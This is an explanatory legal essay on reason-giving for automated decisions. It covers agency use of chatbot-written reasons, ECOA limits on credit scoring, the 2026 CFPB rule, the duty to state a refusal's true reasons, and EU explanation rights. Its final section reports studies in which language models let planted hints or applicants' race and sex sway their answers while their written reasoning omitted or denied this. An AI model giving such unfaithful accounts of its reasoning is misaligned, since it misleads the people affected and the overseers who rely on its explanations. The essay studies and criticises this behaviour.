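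### Is a machine-written reason the agency's own?

McMahon answers that an agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts. That responsibility does not entitle the agency to defend itself with a machine's reasons, because the duty to give reasons requires that someone with authority actually had them.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses that sold livestock on commission complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had cut their fees without hearing or reading their evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and summarise it. Applied to a chatbot, this rule would let an official use a machine's summary or draft if she knew enough about the case to judge whether the draft was right and then agreed with it. The reason would then be hers, just as a minister's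 speech is his own even if somebody else wrote it.

In an invented example, a grants officer decides to refuse a museum's application because the budget doesn't add up. She tells a chatbot to write the letter but forgets to mention the budget, and she signs the letter without reading it. The chatbot has written that the project duplicates another museum's work, which is false and isn't why she refused the application. Nobody has lied, because the officer didn't know what was in the letter. An employment court looking for dishonesty might therefore find no pretext. A court reviewing an agency would judge the refusal on the reason in the letter and send it back, and the officer could not save the decision by raising her valid objection to the budget in court.

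The position is worse if she had no view of her own and just asked the chatbot whether to refuse. The paragraph in the letter is then the only reason anyone has produced, and no official has considered it. She also cannot assume that it describes what led the chatbot to its answer, which is a separate problem that researchers have tested.

The obvious objection is that senior officials have always signed documents they have not read, and courts usually let them. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. If a minister can adopt a junior official's draft after only glancing at it, it seems arbitrary to demand more when a machine wrote the draft.

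One good reply is that the junior official works for the agency, has normally read the file and can explain what she meant. Nobody at the Endowment or DOGE could explain what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's output, and ChatGPT had worked from a few lines in a spreadsheet. A second good reply is that courts presume officials have done their job properly only until the evidence shows otherwise, and machine-written reasons can leave very good evidence that they have not. If only one in 20 of the 1,057 labels had been wrong, a careful reader would have thrown out about 50 of them, but the government could not name one that anyone had rejected.

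## Which factors a credit score may use

Private lenders may usually rely on anything that helps predict repayment, and they do not owe applicants the reasoned justification that courts expect of government agencies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars them from using a short list of factors, normally even when there is strong evidence that a factor predicts default, but it makes an exception for age.

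### The prohibited bases

The Act forbids lenders to discriminate on nine grounds, known as *prohibited bases*. Seven are personal characteristics: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, and age, provided the applicant is old enough to sign a contract. The eighth is receiving income from public assistance, such as social security or unemployment benefit. The ninth is having used, in good faith, a right under federal consumer credit law, for example by disputing an error in a credit report.

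Some of these factors probably predict default. People who dispute debts, for example, may well have more trouble with debt than people who never need to. But if lenders could hold disputes against applicants, few people would dare to use their right to dispute a debt.

Regulation B, the rules under the Act, bars lenders from considering these factors in any system for evaluating applicants, with limited exceptions for age and public assistance. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender also may not use "aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result. Before the Act, lenders often discounted a young wife's salary for this reason. A bank that used such statistics would break the rule even if they were accurate, just as the pension fund in *Manhart* broke the law by using accurate figures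 on lifespan.

Under the same section, a lender may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether the listing is in her name. Directories used to list most married couples under the husband's name, so a listing served as a proxy for sex and marital status as well as showing a settled address.

According to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender may not refuse an applicant because she comes from a particular country but may consider her immigration status. The ban on discrimination also covers the characteristics of people connected with the applicant, so a mortgage lender may not consider the race of the neighbours.

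### What makes a scoring system "sound"

A lender may score age only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB took this definition over from the Federal Reserve, which used to write the rules. It has four conditions:

1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. The developers built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, such as reducing bad debts.
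3. They used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary to keep it predictive.

The first condition excludes rules of thumb and very old data. It is harder to meet than it looks, because a lender knows how accepted applicants repaid their loans but has to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. A model built to find customers who will pay a lot in late fees would probably fail the second condition.

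The third and fourth conditions require the lender to check the system's predictions against what borrowers do. Regulation B sets no timetable for these checks. The commentary suggests comparing the rate of missed payments in each band of scores, or checking whether current applicants still resemble those in the original data. A lender may buy a system from another company, but must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that check, it no longer counts as sound for that lender, even if it works well for other lenders.

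The four conditions concern how developers build a score and how the lender maintains it. None sets a minimum level of accuracy, so a score that predicts only modestly better than chance could satisfy all four.

Regulation B allows a system that fails the conditions but treats it as a *judgmental system*, a category that includes both a loan officer reading a file and an unvalidated neural network. The main consequence is that the lender has much less freedom to consider age.

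### The exception for age

A sound scoring system may give applicants points for their age, but it may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of anyone who is 62 or older. Suppose a lender's data support the following points, where more points mean a better score:

| Age | Points the data support | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–49 | 20 | 20 |
| 50–61 | 12 | 12 |
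| 62 and over | 14 | At least 20 |

The oldest applicants must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group, even if the data support fewer. They must also get at least as many as the lender's own experience supports. If the data supported 26 points for them, the lender would have to give 26, even if no other group got that many.

A 28-year-old with an excellent record loses 10 points compared with a 40-year-old because of how other young people repaid their loans, and the Act allows this. If the lender took 10 points from a woman on equally good evidence about women, it would break the law. The rule also has an odd effect at age 62, when an applicant in this example gains at least 8 points. Giving the oldest group 20 points when the data support 14 makes the score less accurate, and Congress accepted that loss of accuracy.

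Some lenders use separate scorecards for different ages, which can have the same effect as awarding points for age. A lender may use one card for people under 30 and another for everyone else without being treated as scoring age. But if it creates a narrower card for older people, it must make sure the card does not count their age against them as a class.

In a judgmental system, a lender may not refuse someone because he is 60 or 22. It may consider age only to assess something else that is relevant to repayment. For example, if a man close to retirement wants a 30-year mortgage with a 5 per cent deposit, a loan officer may consider whether his pension will cover the payments, and whether selling the house would repay the loan if he died. She might offer him a shorter loan or ask for a larger deposit. Age can also help an applicant, because a short employment history is less worrying in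 someone who has just started work.

Many lenders combine a score with an officer's review. The score may then count age directly, but the officer may not.

For age, the Act reverses the usual demand to treat people as individuals. A lender may generalise about 28-year-olds if it uses a validated model, but a loan officer who has the applicant's whole file may not. The best explanation is that a lender can test a model's generalisation against repayment records, while an officer's hunch about young people is hard to test.

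The law has no such exception for race or sex, so the ban on using them cannot rest only on a fear of false stereotypes. One difference is that most people pass through every age. A borrower who loses points for being 28 can expect to get them back at 40, whereas a woman who lost points for her sex would lose them all her life. This may also help explain the special protection from age 62, since older applicants can't expect to reach an age at which they would be treated better.

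Regulation B bars a scoring system from using public assistance as a variable, however well it predicts default. But in a judgmental system, an officer assessing an applicant individually may consider how long the applicant's benefits are likely to last.

These rules also make it harder to remove a proxy. In the thin-file example, Pope and Sydnor's method requires data on each past borrower's group to take the four extra points off thin files. But a lender may not consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and outside mortgage lending it generally may not ask about them, except to test its own compliance. A car lender that suspected thin files were serving as a proxy for race in its model would have neither the data nor clear permission to correct the model.

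### The 2026 rule

The CFPB's April 2026 rule replaced Regulation B's reference to an "effects test" (disparate impact) with a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for no such test.

The Bureau relies mainly on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that mention effects, such as Title VII, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed grounds. The Bureau adds that the credit statute's exceptions, including the one for age, all permit unequal treatment and that none covers neutral practices with unequal effects, which suggests that Congress did not think such practices needed an exception.

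Opponents have a good reply in a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act about mortgage lending that, like the credit statute, does not mention effects. The Bureau answers that the Court barely explained this part of the decision, and that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless the housing section covered disparate impact. The credit statute has no similar exemption.

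Opponents also point out that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional" when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. The Bureau says the word may only distinguish between degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness. A better answer is that the Bureau's own commentary bans even unconscious unequal treatment, so "intentional" could refer to deliberate unequal treatment.

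The opponents' strongest argument, which the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, is based on fifty years of practice. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies agreed that the Act allowed disparate-impact claims, and Congress has amended the Act several times without objecting. Commenters on the Bureau's proposal added that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

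The Bureau replies that this practice had little legal support. The agencies that wrote Regulation B relied only on committee reports. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims with little analysis, and two others had assumed that the Act allowed them without deciding the question. Some supporters of the rule also dismissed the committee reports because the reports came after Congress wrote the central ban in 1974. That objection is weak, because by the Bureau's own account Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, when it already had the Senate's report.

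The current Supreme Court gives much more weight to the wording, which favours the Bureau, than to the history, which favours its opponents. But the 2015 decision makes the outcome hard to predict. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

### Proxies and intent under the new rule

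The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Redlining therefore remains illegal. The lender that deletes race in good faith and ends up with four extra points on thin files is not liable, at least under this rule.

A lender that discovers the four points and keeps them because they make its score more accurate is a harder case. It would probably be safe too, because it keeps the model in spite of the harm it now knows about, not because of that harm.

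Many commenters warned that this would make discrimination by AI models almost impossible to prove. The Bureau replied that disparate-impact liability could burden developers and discourage models that extend credit to more people, and that the wording of the Act settled the matter regardless of the policy arguments. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own policies, since other laws still require them to watch for disparities. The Bureau declined to address this in the rule.

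The rule also restricts the use of prohibited bases to help people. The Act allows special credit programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. Lenders could once limit some of these programmes to women or members of a racial minority, for example, but commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 to challenge the rule. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

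On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that it challenges the end of the effects test, the limits on special programmes, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. The National Consumer Law Center is helping to represent the plaintiffs. The first case was still under way when they sued, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, and the rule remains in force.

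If a court finds only that the Bureau explained the rule badly or rushed the comment period, the Bureau could issue the same rule again with better reasons, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the first *Chenery* decision. If the court instead holds that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, better reasons will not help, because courts now decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency.

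Even if the Bureau's reading of the Act is wrong, lenders may be protected for now. Under the Act, a lender is not civilly liable for anything it does in good faith in line with an official interpretation, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. A borrower suing over a neutral lending policy would probably have to overcome this defence as well as the Bureau's reading.

### Claims that remain

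Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home equity and home improvement loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the claims rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, which the department cannot overturn.

For car loans, credit cards and other borrowing, people have to rely on state law. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these cover disparate impact. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a neutral policy with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In their lawsuit against New Jersey's rule, the mortgage bankers' lawyers call it "the most expansive and aggressive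 disparate-impact regime in the nation", as quoted in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026).

Depending on the state, the same thin-file model could therefore be open to challenge when a bank uses it for mortgages but not for car loans. One commenter told the Bureau that banks were unlikely to change their compliance programmes much, because they would still face state enforcement and private lawsuits.

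### The EU's limits on data

American lenders may consider any information that the law does not forbid. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, instead requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and a separate directive covers mortgages.

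It also bars lenders from taking information from social networks or using the "special categories" of data that EU privacy law protects, which include race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the information is proven to predict default.

The two systems treat the harmless-looking inputs in Gillis's argument very differently. An American lender may use an applicant's make of phone or the time he applied in a credit score, unless it intends to use them as proxies. A European lender would first have to explain why it needs either fact to assess his finances. That requirement would exclude many weak proxies, but also some useful evidence about people with little credit history.

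EU law may also restrict proxies for sensitive traits more directly. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it may reveal someone's sexual orientation. If courts apply this reasoning to lending, a European lender could break the rules by using data that reveals a sensitive trait, even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

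Sex and age are not among the special categories, but the directive bans discrimination on these and other grounds when people apply for credit. Lenders may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule that lets a lender score age once it has validated its scoring system. In 2018, under earlier law, a Finnish tribunal ordered a lender to stop scoring applicants by sex, age, first language and place of residence. The complainant had no record of missed payments, and the lender had judged him by how people like him repaid their debts.

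## The duty to tell a refused borrower the true reasons

A US lender that scores applicants only on permitted factors can still break the law by misreporting which of them led to a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to send an *adverse action notice* to every applicant it refuses. The lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes a customer's account or worsens its terms, unless it does so to nearly all similar accounts.

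The loan officer who refused a woman because of her debts, but told her that his branch had stopped making car loans, broke this rule. His decision was lawful and may well have been accurate, but the Act still required him to give a *faithful explanation*, one that names the factors that actually produced the decision.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender may not simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear. If it refused an applicant because of the age of her car, it has to tell her so. The regulation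 does not set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The word "actually" rules out reasons that could have justified a refusal but did not cause it. If an applicant passes the credit-scoring stage and an officer then turns her down, the lender must give reasons from the officer's review, even if the score used some of the same factors. If she left a question blank but the lender had enough information to decide without it, the lender cannot give the blank as a reason.

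The commentary also lets lenders cite a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

### Reasons for a score and reasons for a refusal

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a different notice when a lender relies on a credit report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that some information from other outside sources or from the lender's sister companies also triggers a notice. A lender that uses a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and, according to the Federal Reserve, state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

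If the lender used a credit score, it has to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. These factors explain the score, which may not be what led to the refusal. Suppose a man has a respectable score, held down mainly by his short credit history. The lender is satisfied with the score but refuses him because the repayments would take half his income. If the lender told him only about the key factor, his short history, he might wait three years for it to lengthen and then be refused again.

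The commentary therefore provides that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses someone over missed payments on a credit report has to name the missed payments, not just mention the report.

### The Bureau's two circulars

Neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for complex models. The Bureau said so in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The first, in May 2022, dealt with lenders that cannot explain their own models. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new circular on the application of ECOA adverse action notice* (2022), the circular's message was that a model's opacity is no defence. The Bureau announced that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. On that view, a lender would have to stop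 using a model it could not explain, however well the model predicted default.

The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the Bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. The Bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if the true one was missing. For example, a lender whose algorithm refused someone because of her profession could probably not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believed that her profession affected her future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop. In a 2008 lawsuit, the FTC accused one lender of reducing credit for people who used pawn shops and nightclubs.

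The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave the same reasons for all of them in its notice (Federal Register, 2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both in 2026.

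Withdrawing the circulars has limited legal effect because they never bound lenders, and the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the 2026 changes to the regulation concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. The commentary on notices still requires lenders to disclose the factors "actually" scored. Courts may also find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, and NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using withdrawn guidance in lawsuits.

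The practical effect could be larger, because the Bureau said it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that depart from withdrawn guidance. That leaves more of the enforcement to state officials, bank regulators and borrowers. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that AI guidance for banks from one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignored the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

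### Two correct answers from one scorecard

Even an honest lender with a simple model has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and accepts anyone with 60 or more. One applicant, Erin, scores 50.

| Factor | Erin | Average of applicants who just pass | Erin's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Erin's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
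| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 30 | **10** |
| Credit use | 10 | 20 | **10** | 18 | 8 |
| Length of file | 15 | 12 | none (3 above) | 20 | 5 |
| Recent enquiries | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 12 | 76 | 26 |

The commentary describes two acceptable methods of choosing reasons. One compares Erin with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Her largest shortfall is then 10 points for credit use, the share of her available credit that she has borrowed. The other compares her with all applicants, and her largest shortfall is then 10 points for payment history.

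If the lender gives two reasons, it will name payment history and credit use under either method, though in a different order. If it gives three, the third reason under the first method is recent enquiries, for which she lost only one point. Under the second method, it is the length of her file, which is longer than that of a typical applicant who just passes.

Both notices would be accurate. Comparing Erin with people who just passed shows what separated her from a loan, and comparing her with everybody shows where her record is unusually weak. The first comparison is probably more useful to her. If she raised her credit use score to 20, the average for people who just pass, she would reach exactly 60, and paying down a card is usually quicker than repairing a record of late payments. But the lender may use either method, or any other that produces "substantially similar" results.

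### When factors interact

Both methods assume that each factor has a score of its own, which is not true of many machine-learning models. Suppose a model starts everybody at 70 and takes off 20 points only from people who have both high card balances and a short file. Neither factor lowers the score by itself. Frank has both, so he scores 50 and fails.

If the lender tests the factors one at a time, it finds that lower balances would have gained Frank 20 points, and so would a longer file. Together the two factors seem to have lowered his score by 40 points, although he lost only 20. The lender could instead start with an applicant who has neither fault and add them in turn. The first fault then takes off no points and the second takes off 20, so the order determines which fault gets the blame. A common solution, the *Shapley value*, averages each fault's effect over every possible order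 and assigns 10 points to each. This makes the total correct, but no change Frank could make to either factor would gain him 10 points.

The opposite problem arises if the model takes off the same 20 points for one fault as for both. Correcting only one fault then leaves Frank's score at 50, so a lender testing one factor at a time would find no reason for the refusal, much like the auditor who tested Clara's application.

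In the original example, the lender could sensibly tell Frank that it refused him because he had high balances combined with a short file. Regulation B probably doesn't require this. A lender that listed "credit use" and "length of file" separately would have named the factors it scored, and it doesn't have to explain how they worked. But Frank would not learn from that list that fixing either one would be enough.

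A refusal is also hard to explain when the model has hundreds of inputs. Suppose an applicant misses the pass mark by 10 points, and no single input lowered her score by more than half a point. The four largest reductions would account for at most 2 of the 10 points. The lender could explain more of the shortfall by grouping inputs under a heading such as "purchasing history", but that is the kind of vague reason the Bureau objected to in 2023.

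### What the notice is good for

The notice has three main purposes: helping people to correct errors, showing them how to qualify, and exposing discrimination.

The duty probably helps most with correcting errors. A borrower who has never missed a payment but is refused for "delinquent credit obligations" knows at once that something is wrong and where to look. The credit report notice serves the same purpose. A Senate committee, quoted by the Federal Reserve and FTC, called it the Fair Credit Reporting Act's "primary tool" for making sure people discover mistakes in their reports. But a lender that gives "income" as a reason does not have to reveal what income it recorded, so an applicant whose salary was entered with a digit missing may never find out.

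Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Showing people the data makes errors much easier to find, though Frank could not tell from a long list of data which items mattered.

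The notice is less useful as advice on how to qualify. Erin learns that her credit use counted against her, but not that she was 10 points short or how far she would have to reduce her balances. Some reasons, such as the applicant's profession, are no use as advice because few people will change profession to get a car loan.

The duty helps protect against discrimination because an officer who refused a woman for being a woman must either admit it or commit a second violation by giving a false reason. If he writes "excessive debts", she can test that claim, and she could show it was a pretext by finding men with the same debts whom he accepted.

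Finding those men is difficult. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out that a customer refused on a bank's website cannot see whether its system also refuses a disproportionate share of women. Even an accurate notice about her own application doesn't give her that information. Someone has to collect and compare many applicants' results, which a regulator can do far more easily than a borrower.

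### True reasons that hide proxies

A lender can fully comply with the notice rules while using a proxy. In the earlier thin-file example, having few past loans added 14 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk, four of them because having few loans correlates with membership of a protected group.

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25 per cent. An applicant with a thin file scores 26 per cent, so the lender refuses her and gives "limited credit history" as the reason. That reason is true and specific, and the lender did score it. But Pope and Sydnor's method would have cut the penalty for a thin file from 14 percentage points to 10, while raising everybody's starting risk from 12 per cent to 14. She would then have scored 24 per cent and got the loan. The proxy effect therefore led to her refusal, but the lender would give the same reason if the weight on thin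 files contained no proxy effect.

More ordinary records raise the same problem. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a woman spends five years raising children, and a lender then refuses her because of her "length of employment". She can check her employment dates, but she cannot tell whether the factor predicts repayment or mainly identifies mothers.

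Specific reasons still help a little. A nurse who learns that a lender refused her because of her profession may notice that most nurses are women, whereas "insufficient projected income" would give her no clue. A lender that has to disclose the factor may also decide to stop using it. But stating a factor truthfully does not make it lawful to use, as the Bureau noted in a footnote to the 2023 circular. A lender can comply with the duty to disclose reasons while breaking the ban on discrimination, or the reverse.

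### The European right to an explanation

The EU provides similar protection through its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation lists the refusal of an online loan application as one example. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still put her case, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

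American lenders must give reasons whether a model or an officer refused the application, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers only automated decisions. A company might therefore avoid it by arguing that someone else makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, made this argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

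The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave OQ with nobody to ask. The lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied making any decision. The EU's Court of Justice resolved this by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling did not make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful because, as the law firm Heuking (2023) explains, the German court still had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

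US law addresses the same gap by making the lender responsible for explaining a refusal. A credit reporting agency may leave the reasons to the lender, but the lender must give specific ones even if it bought the score from another company, so it needs to learn enough from the seller to explain its decision.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU described what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment that led to the refusal.

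The Court held that CK had a right to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. "Actually" is also a key word in the American commentary. If the score she received differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it, which was also the Bureau's position in 2022. But handing over a complicated formula or describing every step would not be enough, because CK could not be expected to understand it.

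The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This would be more useful than many American notices. The lender could tell Erin how much lower her card balances needed to be, and tell Frank that either lower balances or a longer file would have got him the loan. The lender would still have some choice, because Erin could also have reached 60 by gaining 10 points for payment history, and it might mention only one of these routes. This kind of explanation also would not expose a proxy, because an applicant with a thin file would learn that a thicker one would have got her the loan but would not learn about the four points.

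Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

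This procedure matters because an applicant can rarely tell whether the reasons given are the true ones. The Austrian court's expert thought that CK would need the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year to check the company's account against other people's results. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to all of that. But an authority that has the model and her data can rerun her application, alter the factors the company named and see whether the score changes. The reasons a language model writes for its own decision are harder to check, because they may have little to do with what produced the decision.

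## Whether an AI system's stated reasons match what drove its decision

A bank that uses a language model to assess a loan application can also have it write the refusal letter. The letter will probably be clear and specific, but it may not give the real reasons for the refusal. A language model's training favours text that people find plausible. When the model explains an answer it has just given, it writes the kind of explanation that usually accompanies such an answer, without using a record of the calculations that produced it.

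Asking a model for its reasons before its decision helps to some extent. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out steps before it answers, and the steps can influence the answer because the model bases each new word on all the text before it. That text also includes the application, so the applicant's name can push the model towards "refuse" without appearing in the steps.

Someone who wants to know what drove an AI system's decision can read its written reasoning, change the inputs and see whether the output changes, or examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Most researchers have changed the inputs to find out how far they can trust the written reasoning.

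### Hints that models used without mentioning

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue that favoured a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was (B). The cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

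Another part of that study resembles a discrimination case. The models read about two people, with weak evidence that one of them had done something wrong, and the researchers swapped which person the evidence pointed to. In both versions, the models often chose the same person, the one who fitted a stereotype. They cited the evidence when it pointed to that person and gave a reason to discount it when it pointed to the other. Someone who read only one of the two explanations would have seen nothing wrong with it.

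In 2025 Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers planted six kinds of hint in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

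These percentages vary greatly from test to test. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training. In a third experiment, reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A lender therefore cannot assume that a disclosure rate from one of these tests applies to mortgages.

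The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and argue differently each time. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but they still did it.

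*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because every explanation is selective, and the steps a model wrote may have contributed to its answer even though something else affected it too. But the argument is little help to a US lender, because an explanation that omits the deciding factor omits a principal reason.

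### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning would reveal discrimination in hiring. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

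The instruction worked in a simple version of the test. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Title VII protects white and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else, so an employer could not defend a gap on the ground that it favoured Black or female candidates.

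Requiring written reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10 per cent limit. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex in the reasoning. The researchers then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no acknowledgement of either in the reasoning.

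Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, which a model cannot solve without working through the steps. A model can accept or reject a résumé without doing so, and almost every résumé contains grounds for either decision. If that is right, written reasoning is least reliable for the judgments discrimination law is most concerned with, where an employer can also most easily invent a pretext.

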